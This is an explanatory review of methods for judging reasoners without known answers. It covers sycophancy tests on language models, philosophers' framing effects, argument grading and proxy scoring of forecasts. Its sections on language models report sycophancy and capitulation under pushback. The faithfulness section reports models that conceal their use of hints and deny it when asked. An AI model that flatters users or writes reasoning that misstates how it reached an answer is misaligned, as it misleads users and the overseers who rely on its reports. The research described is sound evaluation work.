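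Shapira and colleagues told models what share of earlier questions a source had answered correctly, and the models adopted the source's suggestion more often when that share was higher. The suggestion was always wrong, but the models had no way of knowing that. Shapira and colleagues argue that an update should be judged by the support available at the time, much as a bad outcome doesn't discredit a careful doctor.

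A user's own opinion can be evidence too. In *BASIL*, Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) try to separate a reasonable response to that evidence from *sycophancy*, the tendency to side with the user more than the evidence warrants. They ask a model for the same probability when nobody gives an opinion, when an unnamed third party predicts the outcome, and when the user does. If the model gives 0.67, 0.72 and 0.85, the rise to 0.72 may be a reasonable response to an opinion, and the further 0.13 is sycophancy. This reading assumes that the user knows no more than the third party, which may be false if, for example, the user asks how a negotiation will end and is one of the negotiators.

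Atwell and colleagues also check each answer against the model's own estimates. Suppose a model gives an outcome a 0.5 chance before seeing some evidence, and estimates that the evidence is twice as likely if the outcome will occur than if it won't. By Bayes' rule, it should move to 0.67. If it gives 0.85 when the user expects the outcome, its error is 0.18. But a model that reacts too weakly to the evidence might give 0.55 without the user's opinion and 0.65 with it, so siding with the user brings it closer to 0.67. Atwell and colleagues call this being right for the wrong reason. In their experiments, siding with the user mostly increased the error of models that already reacted too strongly.

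Neither measure requires a correct answer, so Atwell and colleagues could apply them to judgments about whether an action was moral or culturally acceptable. But the second measure doesn't test whether the model's own estimates are reasonable, so a model with absurd estimates could get a perfect score.

### Order and wording among philosophers

A tester can check whether moral philosophers' expertise protects them from irrelevant influences, even though there are no agreed answers to check that expertise against. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy, nearly all PhDs, and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects.

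Each participant rated two cases in which a runaway boxcar is about to kill five people. In Switch, someone can divert it onto a track where it will kill one person instead. The other case was either Push, in which someone pushes a hiker into its path, or Drop, in which someone pulls a lever that drops a person there. Participants saw the cases in random order and rated them from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad).

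| Share rating the two cases the same | Switch first | Switch second |
|---|---|---|
| Switch and Push | 24% | 45% |
| Switch and Drop | 46% | 70% |

These figures combine both groups, and philosophers were not reliably less affected than the others. Switch scored 3.2 on average when it came first and 4.2 when it came second. People who had just condemned pushing the hiker apparently found it harder to approve of the switch.

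Wording had an even larger effect. Participants chose between a program that would certainly save 200 of 800 people from a disease and one with a 25% chance of saving everyone, or made a similar choice about a nuclear accident. When the options described how many would die, 79% of philosophers chose the gamble, compared with 32% when the same options described how many would be saved. The figures for the other participants were 83% and 43%. So nearly half of the philosophers, and possibly more, would have answered differently if they had read the other description.

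Schwitzgebel and Cushman asked half of the participants to think about other ways of describing each case and made them wait 15 seconds before answering. These participants took about twice as long but were just as affected by the order of the cases. So were philosophers who said they were experts on these problems, and those who said their opinions had been stable beforehand. Among 99 professors specializing in ethics, the share rating the two boxcar cases the same rose from 26% to 56% when Switch came second. The change was smaller among other philosophers (42% to 52%), though the difference between the groups could be due to chance.

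### Can order carry information?

Bayes' rule implies that the order of the evidence should not affect the final credence, as Sarnoff (2025) explains in *The Structure of Sequential Updating*. If one piece of evidence triples the odds and another halves them, even odds become 1.5 to 1 whichever comes first. Sarnoff's experiments also test whether people's latest credence sums up everything they have learned so far. If it does, two people with the same credence should respond alike to the same new evidence, however they reached that credence.

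The order of events can be evidence. A smile that turns into a frown suggests something different from a frown that turns into a smile. Horne and Livengood (2017), in *Ordering effects, updating effects, and the specter of global skepticism*, add that people may learn something from the first case that properly affects their view of the second. They call this an *updating effect*, and reserve *genuine ordering effect* for a difference that remains after people have seen everything. In Moreira and de Barros's (2021) Bayesian model, answering a question is a small experiment on one's own beliefs, so the order of the questions can change the judgments.

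This reply has some force against the boxcar ratings, because people who rated Switch first had not yet seen the other case. It is less convincing for specialists, who already knew both cases well. A fairer test is to ask for a judgment after people have seen both cases. In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012), Schwitzgebel and Cushman asked philosophers about the doctrine of double effect, which holds that killing someone as a means of saving others is worse than killing someone as a side effect. The doctrine was endorsed by 62% of those who saw Switch first and 46% of those who saw it second. In the later study the figures were 59% and 62%, so the evidence that order affects philosophers' principles is weak.

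The reply doesn't apply to the effect of wording, since that comparison used only the first scenario each person read. David Mandel offered a different defense, that people may read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200" and "600 will die" as "at least 600". The safe option would then be better in one version than in the other. Schwitzgebel and Cushman answer that experts should know the numbers are exact, and that the same wording had a weaker effect when the scenario came second. They accept that some other rational explanation may exist.

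Horvath and Wiegmann, in *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, tested five framing effects on moral philosophers and laypeople. Framing affected both groups overall, and the effect was somewhat smaller among philosophers, but the difference was not statistically significant. The disease wording again had the largest effect. In another scenario, where a man can divert a shark from five swimmers towards one fisherman, mentioning the people saved rather than the person killed significantly changed only the laypeople's answers. That result would not be significant after correcting for the number of scenarios tested. Horvath and Wiegmann conclude that philosophers may have an advantage in some cases, but that only experiments can show which ones.

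### Language models under pressure

Huang and Zhang used 240 short moral stories to test 11 leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. They measured how often a model's verdict changed under pressure, without assuming that any verdict was correct. The results depended heavily on the kind of pressure. GPT-5 mini changed its verdict 38 percentage points more often than in the control when the user stated the opposite opinion, but only 5 points more often when the user just expressed doubt. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the increases were 13 points for the opposite opinion and 22 for doubt. Across ten of the models, the rankings on the two kinds of pressure were almost unrelated, with an average correlation of −0.01. Models ranked by a single sycophancy score can therefore rank differently on another reasonable test.

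The effects were about 40 points larger on stories where a model's own answers had been divided before any pressure. This is partly appropriate, because a weak reason should matter more to someone who is undecided. But some models' answers also shifted on stories where all 21 of their earlier answers had agreed. The answer format also affected the results. When Huang and Zhang asked for a yes or no, pressure often pushed models towards "no", whether the question was if the action was wrong or if it was acceptable. Averaging over the two phrasings removes only part of this bias.

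Moral stories cannot show whether a model that changed its answer was correcting itself or giving in, so Huang and Zhang also used arithmetic problems with known answers. Under pressure, Claude Sonnet 4.6 usually redid the calculation, and between 85% and 94% of its replies with visible working ended on the correct side. It gave up wrong answers far more often than right ones. Haiku 4.5 was more likely to give up right answers, and most of its changes came without any visible calculation, but a count of changed answers would treat both models' behavior as the same fault.

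Whether pushback does more harm than good also depends on how often the model was right to begin with. Let a be the share of answers that are right, d the rate at which pushback makes the model switch from right to wrong, and c the rate at which it corrects wrong answers. Pushback raises accuracy only if

(1 − a) × c > a × d, or equivalently a < c / (c + d)

*No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) reports that, under pushback, two small models abandoned 41.8% and 43.1% of their right answers but corrected only 12.5% and 14.0% of their wrong ones. At those rates, pushback would help only a model that was right less than a quarter of the time. A follow-up, *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026), found that the two rates became equal in models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Even at equal rates, pushback makes a model that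 is usually right less accurate. For example, if both rates are 20%, a model that starts with 80 right answers out of 100 loses 16 and gains 4.

The follow-up also separates models that switch to a wrong answer from those that abandon a right answer without choosing another. For one small model, counting abandoned answers changed which of two kinds of pushback looked more damaging.

Tests that demand a one-word reply may exaggerate sycophancy and understate how well models can correct themselves when challenged. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) reports that when models cannot finish reasoning before they reply, giving in and self-correction rise and fall together. When models have enough room to reason, the two no longer do so, and self-correction becomes the larger effect.

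A model's accuracy does not show how it will respond when someone argues back. *Who Flips?* (2026) compared seven leading models and found that even those with similar ordinary accuracy differed greatly in how often they abandoned right answers after a counterargument. Models also abandoned right answers more often when the counterargument was attributed to themselves.

### Resisting without becoming stubborn

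Claude Opus 5 did not move under pressure in Huang and Zhang's moral stories, but Shapira and colleagues' factual questions suggest this may be because it resists suggestions in general. It adopted the suggestion 21% of the time when it came from the user and 27% when it came from a credible source. In half of these questions, the model had first answered wrongly and the suggestion was right, so Opus 5 was also rejecting good corrections. Claude Sonnet 5 adopted the user's suggestion 78% of the time and the credible source's 98% of the time. It followed users too readily but distinguished more between users and credible sources, with a gap of 20 points compared with 6 for Opus 5.

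Sycophancy seems to come partly from relying too much on any statement in the conversation. The four models Shapira and colleagues tested followed a user's false belief at about the same rate whether the user or only a private grader would see the answer, so pleasing the user does not fully explain the behavior. In two smaller models, Shapira and colleagues set to zero the 1,000 weights, out of billions, that contributed most to sycophancy. The models became less sycophantic and kept most of their other abilities, but accepted fewer corrections from credible sources.

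Training can produce the same side effect. Ma and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to keep its right answers when a user questioned them. On a set of fact-checking questions, it changed right answers 33 points less often, but its rate of correcting wrong answers when shown evidence also fell, by about 50 points. Training on both skills together reduced the rate of changing right answers by 26 points without lowering the rate of correcting wrong ones. However, the two skills did not improve together in 7 of 16 combinations of model and question set.

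In *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024) had two small models discuss trivia questions, with each discussion branching into many possible conversations. The researchers scored each reply by whether it was correct and how many correct answers followed from it, then trained models to prefer the higher-scoring replies. Some models learned only from examples of resisting bad arguments, some only from examples of accepting good ones, and some from an equal mix. The table gives average results for Llama 3.1 70B.

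| Training | False claims adopted after persuasion | Accuracy before "Are you sure?" | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 73% | 40% |
| Accepting only | 86% | 65% | 56% |
| Resisting only | 15% | 44% | 43% |
| Balanced | 23% | 73% | 73% |

The model trained only to resist did best at rejecting false claims, and questioning its answers barely changed its accuracy. But it was right less than half the time, with results that varied widely between training runs. The balanced model adopted somewhat more false claims but stayed as accurate as the original model. Whether it switched answers depended mainly on how plausible it found each one, and little on how confident the other speaker sounded, which comes close to meeting the criterion.

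All these studies of training used questions with known answers, both to decide which changes were improvements and to score the results. *Suppressing Pressure, Amplifying Evidence* (2026) relies less on such questions. Its benchmark, CoPE-Bench, starts with questions a model answers correctly, then adds unsupported pressure from a user, a passage supporting a different answer, or both. The passages are deliberately false, and the benchmark counts a model as stubborn if it keeps its original answer despite one. This fairly tests whether a model uses the text it is given, but some of the stubbornness it detects may be good judgment, since a well-informed person who read that Paris was in Italy would doubt the text.

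### Forethought's proposal

*Design Sketches* (2025), from Forethought, a research organization that studies the effects of advanced AI, proposes a public set of tests for "epistemic virtue" in AI systems. Several use the cue-swap design. To detect loyalty to a model's creator, a tester would describe the same situation twice and change only which company, ideology or client is involved. To detect sycophancy, the tester would change the user's apparent views or reverse which answer would flatter the user. The tester doesn't need to know the correct answer for either test. However, a company's name can be evidence, like a source's track record, so the descriptions must include everything relevant about the company's past conduct.

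Other parts of the proposal do require checking answers against facts. Forethought would score probability estimates against outcomes and penalize hedging that hides what a model is committed to. In a "pedantic mode", a program would list every claim a careful reader could take from an answer and compare each with sources. Forethought suggests publishing regular rankings for journalists and other users, which would reward developers for improving. It also suggests sometimes changing the methods so that developers cannot simply train for the test.

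The proposal is a sketch with no results yet. Its list of virtues includes resistance to sycophancy but no test of whether a model changes its answer when it has good reason to, so a model that never changed its answer would get a perfect score for resistance. A tester could partly fix this, without knowing the correct answers, by raising a source's stated track record from 50% to 90% and checking that the model gives the source's testimony more weight.

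## The quality of the argument itself

Most reasoners can give reasons for their answers, and a judge can assess how well those reasons support the conclusion. Logicians have long studied how well reasons support conclusions in arguments in general. Psychologists and computer scientists have tested whether people and programs can grade real arguments reliably.

### Validity, soundness and strength

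An argument is *valid* if its conclusion must be true whenever all its premises are true. An example is "All the town's bridges are steel, and the Mill Bridge is one of them, so the Mill Bridge is steel." This argument is valid even if the Mill Bridge is stone, because then one of the premises must be false. An argument is *sound* if it is valid and its premises are true. An example is "Every whale is a mammal, and no mammal is a fish, so no whale is a fish."

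A judge can check an argument's validity without knowing whether its conclusion is true, but not its soundness, because showing that an argument is sound also shows that its conclusion is true. Validity alone is a weak requirement. "The bridge is unsafe, so the bridge is unsafe" is valid, and anyone can make an argument valid by adding the premise that if its other premises are true, so is its conclusion.

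In most everyday arguments, people aim only for *inductive strength*, meaning that the premises make the conclusion probable without guaranteeing it. If 190 of 200 bridges of a certain design lasted a century, a new bridge of that design probably will too. New information can weaken a strong argument even if every premise remains true, which cannot happen with a valid argument. If all ten failures were among the 12 bridges that stood by the sea, and the new bridge is also by the sea, its chance of lasting falls from 95% to about 17%.

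### Taking an argument apart

In 1977, the philosophers Ralph Johnson and Anthony Blair proposed three tests for arguments in ordinary language. The premises should be *acceptable* to a reasonable and informed audience, *relevant* to the conclusion, and together *sufficient* to support it. In 1958, Stephen Toulmin had divided arguments into parts by each part's function.

Both approaches apply to this argument, whose conclusion nobody can check yet: "The Mill Bridge will probably need replacing within ten years. Inspectors found rust in 12 of its 40 cables, and three nearby bridges with similar rust all needed replacing within ten years."

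| Toulmin's part | Its job | In this argument |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | What the arguer wants to establish | The bridge will need replacing within ten years |
| Grounds | The facts offered in support | 12 of the 40 cables have rust |
| Warrant | The rule that links the grounds to the claim | Bridges with this much rust need replacing within ten years |
| Backing | Support for the warrant | The three nearby bridges |
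| Qualifier | How firmly the arguer makes the claim | "Probably" |
| Rebuttal | Circumstances in which the claim would fail | None given, though the town might replace the rusty cables |

Toulmin's scheme exposes the unstated warrant and the missing rebuttal, and the three tests help a judge decide how much they matter. The premise about rust is acceptable if the inspectors were competent and had nothing to gain from a new bridge. It is relevant because rust weakens cables. Sufficiency is the main problem. Three bridges are few, and the arguer may have picked them because they needed replacing. If 20 nearby bridges had similar rust and 17 of them lasted more than ten years, every premise would still be true but the argument would be poor. A judge can raise this doubt without knowing what will happen to the Mill Bridge, but needs facts about bridges that are not in the argument to resolve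 it.

### Liking the conclusion

The main obstacle to judging arguments this way is that people rate an argument more highly when they agree with its conclusion. Evans, Barston and Pollard (1983), in *On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning*, measured this *belief bias* in students at Plymouth Polytechnic. One of their arguments was that no addictive things are cheap and some cigarettes are cheap, so some cigarettes are not addictive. This argument is valid, but its conclusion is unbelievable. Swapping the terms in the conclusion gives an invalid argument for something believable, that some addictive things are not cigarettes. If expensive cigarettes were the only addictive things, the premises could still be true, but this conclusion would be false.

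The researchers told the students to assume that the premises were true and to accept a conclusion only if it had to follow from them. The table shows how often the students accepted each kind.

| Argument | Experiment 1 (24 students) | Experiment 2 (64 students) | Experiment 3 (32 students) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, believable conclusion | 92% | 86% | 91% |
| Valid, unbelievable conclusion | 46% | 62% | 53% |
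| Invalid, believable conclusion | 92% | 66% | 67% |
| Invalid, unbelievable conclusion | 8% | 13% | 6% |

In the first experiment, students accepted believable conclusions equally often whether or not the conclusions followed from the premises. Validity affected their judgments only when they disbelieved the conclusion, and even then they rejected more than half of the valid arguments. The bias remained in the second experiment, when some students saw only the premises instead of a passage of about 80 words, and in the third, when the instructions emphasized logical necessity more.

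Evans and colleagues suggest that people may check an argument's logic only when they doubt its conclusion. People may instead check every argument but fall back on their beliefs when the premises neither prove nor contradict the conclusion.

Outside the laboratory, disbelieving a conclusion can be a good reason to distrust an argument. Someone who knows that all cigarettes are addictive can infer that the valid argument above has a false premise. But a judge who rates arguments this way cannot use the ratings as evidence about the conclusion, because the judge's opinion of the conclusion has already influenced them.

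Belief bias also affects judgments of more ordinary arguments. In Wolfe and Kurby's *Belief in the Claim of an Argument Increases Perceived Argument Soundness* (2016), people found one-sentence arguments about spanking and television violence sounder when they already believed the claim. PsyPost's *People struggle to separate argument quality from their own political opinions* describes a study that used two nearly identical political arguments, one left-leaning and one right-leaning, neither of which made sense. Left- and right-leaning participants gave higher ratings to the argument that matched their own politics.

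In 1997, the psychologists Keith Stanovich and Richard West introduced the Argument Evaluation Test, which statistically separates people's ability to judge arguments from their opinions. *How to test rationality?*, a discussion on The Philosophy Forum, describes its 23 items. In each, a man called Dale states a belief and a reason for it, a critic objects, and Dale replies. Test-takers rate the strength of Dale's reply and separately say how much they agree with his belief. Their ratings of the reply are compared with the median rating of eight experts. For one reply, the experts' median was 1.5, between "very weak" and "weak", and the test-takers' average was 1.93.

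For each person, the researchers fit the equation

rating of the reply = b × experts' rating + c × own agreement with Dale's belief + constant

with every variable converted to the same scale. The person's score is b, which shows how closely their ratings follow the experts' once their own opinions are taken into account. Suppose someone's ratings correlate at 0.5 with the experts' ratings and at 0.4 with their own opinions, and those opinions correlate at 0.2 with the experts' ratings. Then b = (0.5 − 0.4 × 0.2)/(1 − 0.2²) ≈ 0.44 and c = (0.4 − 0.5 × 0.2)/(1 − 0.2²) ≈ 0.31. This person responds to the quality of the replies but also favors those on their own side.

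The calculation adjusts for the test-taker's opinions but not for the experts', so if the eight experts had favored one side, someone who judged every reply fairly would lose marks.

### How far graders agree

After the attacks of September 11, 2001 and the mistaken assessment of Iraq's weapons, the United States set standards for reasoning in intelligence reports. Among other things, analysts must explain their uncertainty, separate evidence from assumptions, consider alternatives and argue clearly. Official graders apply these standards with a detailed rating scale.

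In *Better Together*, Marcoci, Burgman and colleagues (2019) tested whether graders using this scale agree. They recruited 15 people with experience of marking essays, trained them for two hours, and had each grade the same 64 reports on invented intelligence problems. They measured agreement with the *intraclass correlation*, which is close to 1 when most of the variation in scores comes from differences between reports and close to 0 when most of it comes from differences between graders. For a single grader it was 0.37, which is usually considered poor.

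Averaging several graders' scores helps because their individual quirks partly cancel out. If a single grader's reliability is r, a standard formula predicts that the average of k graders will have a reliability of

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

| Graders | Predicted by the formula | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | | 0.37 |
| 2 | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| 6 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| 15 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

Marcoci and colleagues recommend at least three graders. By the formula, reaching a reliability of 0.8 would take seven. Improving the scale can also help. Dropping the criterion about visual information raised the reliability of three graders to 0.76, almost as much as doubling their number would. Some graders complained that the scale rewarded headings and other visible features over good reasoning, and one noted that a report could score very well without answering the question.

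In *The ODNI Rating Scale Issues Abound*, van Gelder (2019) writes that the official procedure has two graders agree on an evaluation and a third check it. The figures above come from averaging separate scores, so they don't show how reliable that procedure is.

It is also unclear how much training helps. Marcoci, Vercammen and Burgman (2018), in *ODNI as an analytic ombudsman*, found a reliability of 0.29 (95% CI −0.33 to 0.65) among untrained students and 0.61 (95% CI −0.10 to 0.89) among trained ones. The intervals overlap so much that the difference could easily be due to chance.

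Reliable grades are a useful indicator only if well-argued reports also tend to be more accurate. *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence* (Mandel and Tetlock, 2018) argues that the intelligence community's standards grew out of the views of prominent insiders, and that nobody has tested them systematically.

*Validating a forced-choice method for eliciting quality-of-reasoning judgments* (Marcoci, Webb and colleagues, 2023) provides better evidence, using 279 written arguments from teams working on problems with known solutions, such as logic puzzles and identifying where a photo was taken. Judges read two teams' arguments about the same problem and chose the better justified one instead of scoring each. They weren't told how accurate either team was. When one team had been more accurate, novices chose its argument 62% of the time and experts 74%, compared with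 50% for guessing.

On these problems, judgments of argument quality indicate accuracy. But the judges also saw the problems, and some could have worked out the answers. An expert who knows the right answer may prefer whichever argument reaches it, which wouldn't be possible on a problem that none of the judges could solve.

### Scoring a model's reasoning step by step

Graders can score the reasoning that language models write out before they answer. *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* (Lee and Hockenmaier, 2025) sorts the many criteria that researchers use into four groups.

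| Criterion | Question about each step | Example of failure | Needs the correct answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groundedness | Does it fit the facts in the question and any documents supplied? | Saying that Einstein died in 1965 when the question gives 1955 | No |
| Validity | Is it free of errors, given the earlier steps? | Einstein was born in 1879 and died at 76, so he died in 1965 | No |
| Coherence | Have earlier steps supplied what it needs? | Adding 42 to a total when nothing explains where the 42 came from | No |
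| Utility | Does it help to reach the correct answer? | A correct calculation that leads nowhere | Yes |

Coherence here concerns the order of explanation, not probabilities. Validity is looser than in logic, since some researchers count a step as valid if it merely doesn't contradict earlier ones. Researchers often measure utility as the chance of reaching the correct answer from a given step, so a judge who lacks the answer cannot use this measure. Bad steps can still lead to correct answers. Lee and Hockenmaier cite a study of olympiad-level mathematics in which 51.8% of solutions with correct answers contained reasoning errors.

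*What Defines Good Reasoning in LLMs?* (Do, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) scores each step for relevance to the question and for coherence, meaning whether it follows from earlier steps. The grader, a language model, sees only the question and the steps so far, so a later success or failure cannot influence its scores. Its judgments of whether steps were correct were often much closer to those of human experts than when it saw the whole solution. With one large model as the grader, agreement on grade-school problems rose from 75% to 93%. Agreement on relevance and coherence, the two qualities the method was designed to measure, hardly changed.

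Relevance and coherence may still help predict success. Among solutions with at least one error, 52% of those in which every step was relevant and coherent reached the correct answer, compared with 24% of the rest. The comparison involved only about 50 flawed solutions, so these figures are rough.

*TRACE* (Kim and Yang, 2026) scores reasoning by its Toulmin structure. A small program labels each sentence by its role, such as claim, evidence or warrant, and two further labels cover remarks in which the model checks its own thinking. Certain labels and sequences, such as evidence followed by a claim, raise the score. Across seven models and 39 sets of questions, the score correlated with accuracy at 0.74.

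Part of that correlation may reflect how hard the questions were. All seven models had lower accuracy and lower scores on SuperGPQA, a set of difficult specialist questions, than on the MMLU exam's college subjects. On a mathematics competition, DeepSeek R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same score (0.581 and 0.582), but R1 solved 92% of the problems and Claude solved 32%.

The scoring also penalizes caution. A sentence that makes a plain claim can earn full marks, but one that adds "probably" earns half. Toulmin treated such qualifiers as a normal part of an argument, and a well-calibrated reasoner needs them. The program doesn't check whether the evidence is true or the warrant reasonable. The personnel officer in an earlier section, who judged honesty by the width of applicants' faces, could write a perfectly structured argument: this applicant has a wide face, people with wide faces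 are dishonest, so this applicant is dishonest.

Some other measures depend on outside answers or reasons. *Filtered Reasoning Score* (Pathak, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to grade the solutions in which another model was most confident. Two models that each solved 63.6% of a set of mathematics problems differed by 16.5 points out of 100 on this score, so it measures more than accuracy. But the grader is given the correct answer, so the method works only when the answer is known. Seeing the answer could also cause outcome bias, if the grader looks harder for faults in solutions with wrong answers. On a five-point scale, the grader's marks were within one point of human marks 78% of the time, compared with 52% for two sets of random marks.

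*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) instead compares a model's reasons with those of human experts. In one example, OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini both preferred the same set of advertisements. The experts had given four reasons, including that the other set was too long and left out the product's name. o3 gave three of the four, while o3-mini gave none of them and praised the layout and emoji. Even the best models matched only about 40% of the experts' reasons. The comparison can expose a right verdict reached for poor reasons, but it gives no credit for a good reason that the experts missed.

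### Whether the text shows the reasoning

Written reasoning can be well argued without being *faithful*, which means accurately representing the process that produced the answer. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) takes this definition from Jacovi and Goldberg.

The same doubt arises with people. In their second experiment, Evans and colleagues asked 48 of the students to explain their answers. Of the 29 who accepted a valid argument with an unbelievable conclusion, 24 mentioned both premises, compared with 1 of the 19 who rejected it. Those who rejected it were more likely to mention irrelevant information. They may have reasoned from that information, or they may have rejected the conclusion first and then looked for something to say.

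Researchers can test this in language models by adding a hint to the question, such as a suggested answer, and checking whether the model follows the hint without mentioning it. *Reasoning Consistency Scanning* (Santano, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues in which the written reasoning mentioned the hint in fewer than 20% of the cases where models had used one. In later work by Walden and Wanner, models denied relying on hints even when asked directly. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites a study that found frequent unfaithfulness in natural settings as well, without planted hints.

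Other tests alter the reasoning itself. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) describes experiments in which Lanham and colleagues inserted mistakes into a model's reasoning or replaced it with meaningless filler. If the answer stays the same, the model probably did not depend on what it wrote. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) calls this dependence *necessity* and adds two other requirements, that the text determine the answer and that it include everything in the question that affected the answer. A model that follows a hint without mentioning it fails the last requirement.

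Faithfulness also depends on the task. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that models sometimes keep writing long after they have settled on an answer, but that their reasoning tends to be faithful when they need it to perform well. Written reasoning may therefore be a better guide to how a model solved a long calculation than to how it reached a moral opinion, which it could have given without writing any reasoning. But a judge most needs a criterion that does not depend on the answers when the questions are moral.

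A tester can check some claims about reasons without knowing the correct answer. *Position* (2026) describes a method that changes the factors a model called decisive and checks whether the model's behavior changes accordingly. If a model predicts that the Mill Bridge will need replacing because of rust, the tester can ask again about the same bridge without rust. If the model makes the same prediction just as confidently, rust was not the deciding factor.

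When only a transcript is available, a judge can at least check whether the answer fits the reasoning. Santano used a language model to do this for three other models on several safety tests. The share of mismatches ranged from 0% to 26%, and was generally higher on multiple-choice questions than on open-ended moral ones. On test examples with known faults, the checker classified none of the five with self-contradictory reasoning correctly. A match would not show that the reasoning was faithful, because a model can write a fitting justification for an answer it reached in some other way.

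An unfaithful text can still be a good argument. A proof is valid however its author found it, and a reader who can check every step does not need to trust the author. But a judge deciding whether to trust the same reasoner on another question needs either a faithful text or evidence that the reasoner's answers tend to be more accurate when its arguments are better.

One useful check is to ask the model, in a separate session, to argue for the opposite conclusion. If its case that the Mill Bridge will last scores as highly as its case for replacing the bridge, the scores reflect skill in writing arguments and give no reason to prefer either conclusion. If one case scores much higher, the evidence may favor it, but a grader who already believed that conclusion could produce the same gap.

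## Agreement with other reasoners as a substitute for the answers

Judging reasoners by how far they agree with others can help a judge who doesn't know the correct answers. But this method depends entirely on the reasoners' conclusions, so it can't help a judge who must keep those out of the assessment. Anyone who reaches an unpopular conclusion will score badly, however good the reasoning was.

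### Scoring forecasts against the crowd

*Proxy scoring* uses a group's combined forecast in place of the outcome. Himmelstein, Budescu and Ho (2021), in *Proxy Scores as a Real Time Forecaster Evaluation Tool*, give the example of a doctoral student who sees a 15% chance of finishing a dissertation by the end of 2022, while a crowd of experts says 25%. The squared distance between the two forecasts is 0.1² = 0.01. Another version calculates the Brier score the student should expect if the crowd is right:

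0.25 × (0.15 − 1)² + 0.75 × (0.15 − 0)² = 0.1975

This equals the squared distance of 0.01 plus 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875. The second term is the same for everyone who answers the question, so the two versions rank people identically if they all answered the same questions.

Forecasts can be scored against the crowd's forecast even if the crowd is not exactly right. Witkowski, Atanasov and colleagues (2017) proved in *Proper Proxy Scoring Rules* that squared distance from a proxy, such as the crowd's forecast, gives the best expected score to the most accurate forecast if the proxy is unbiased, meaning that it equals the true probability on average. Suppose the true probability is 0.7 and the crowd is equally likely to say 0.6 or 0.8. Someone who says 0.7 has an expected squared distance of 0.01, compared with 0.02 for someone who says 0.6. But if the crowd is equally likely to say 0.4 or 0.6,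 the best expected score goes to whoever says 0.5, even though the true probability is still 0.7.

A plain average of forecasts is often too cautious. In an example from Witkowski and colleagues, a coin lands heads either 80% or 20% of the time, with each equally likely. Two people each toss it once in private, see heads and forecast a 0.68 chance of heads on the next toss. Two heads are stronger evidence than one, so the best forecast from their combined information is about 0.76. If both had watched the same toss, it would still be 0.68. Witkowski and colleagues therefore push the average forecast m away from 0.5, using the formula

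m² / (m² + (1 − m)²)

which turns 0.6 into 0.69. How far to push depends on how much information the forecasters share, which the forecasts alone do not reveal.

### Whether proxy scores find accurate forecasters

Witkowski and colleagues tested proxy scores on 210 pairs of forecasters from the Good Judgment Project. They used proxy scores on up to 30 questions to pick the better forecaster in each pair, then compared the pair's Brier scores on 30 other questions. When they picked using 30 questions, the forecaster with the better proxy score had the better Brier score on the other questions 65% of the time, compared with 71% when they picked by Brier score. When they picked using four questions or fewer, proxy scores did slightly better than Brier scores.

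Atanasov and Himmelstein report that, among 515 forecasters in the same project, proxy scores on one half of a person's questions correlated at 0.60 with errors on the other half. Past Brier scores did better, at 0.74, but no other measure that ignored outcomes came close to 0.60. In a separate study of 175 people and 11 events, proxy scores correlated with errors at 0.44 across different questions and 0.66 on the same questions. Some of the 0.66 is automatic, because whenever the crowd is right, those who agree with it are right too.

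Proxy scores, which compare a forecast with other people's forecasts, can measure ability well with few questions because they depend less on luck than Brier scores, which favored the reckless surgeon in most single cases. If an event has a 0.7 chance of happening, a forecast of 0.4 gets a better Brier score than a forecast of 0.7 in 30% of cases. When both are scored against a crowd forecast of 0.65, the 0.7 forecast always scores better. *Psychometric Measurement of Forecasters Using the Wisdom of Crowds* reports that in a study of 894 people, scores based on other people's forecasts measured ability more efficiently than scores based on outcomes.

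Proxy scores are better at exposing bad forecasters than at ranking good ones. Himmelstein and colleagues found that choosing forecasters by proxy score worked mainly by excluding people who make large errors. A single forecaster chosen this way was about as accurate as the average of a much larger random group. A forecaster who is more accurate than the crowd gets a worse proxy score than one who copies it. If the true probability is 0.9 and the crowd says 0.7, a forecaster who says 0.9 gets a penalty of 0.04, while one who says 0.7 gets none.

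The method also works for language models. In *Proxy Scoring Enables Benchmarking LLM Forecasters Without Waiting for Outcomes*, Hege and Kutyniok (2026) scored each model against the combined forecasts of other models. The scores predicted future performance almost as well as Brier scores did and varied less over time. The results depended heavily on how the forecasts were combined, and simple means and medians could perform poorly.

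A judge who can test the forecasters directly may not need a crowd. *The Forecasting Proficiency Test* presents a one-hour test that combines reasoning tasks with real forecasting questions. Scores explained 75% of the variation in people's accuracy on a wide range of events. The top 20% of test-takers forecast about as accurately as superforecasters. But a cutoff at the 75th percentile would have excluded a third of the superforecasters. The test relies on tasks and events with known answers, so using it to choose advisers on unanswerable questions means assuming that skill carries over, as with any other record on checkable questions.

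### Predicting what another group will say

*Reciprocal scoring* divides forecasters into groups and rewards each person for predicting the median forecast of another group. Karger, Monrad and colleagues proposed it in *Reciprocal Scoring* (2021) for questions that nobody can settle, such as how many deaths a policy would have prevented. If the other group's median is 0.30, someone who predicted 0.35 has a squared error of 0.0025 and someone who predicted 0.60 has one of 0.09. Forecasters who expect the other group to work hard and get close to the truth therefore have an incentive to do the same.

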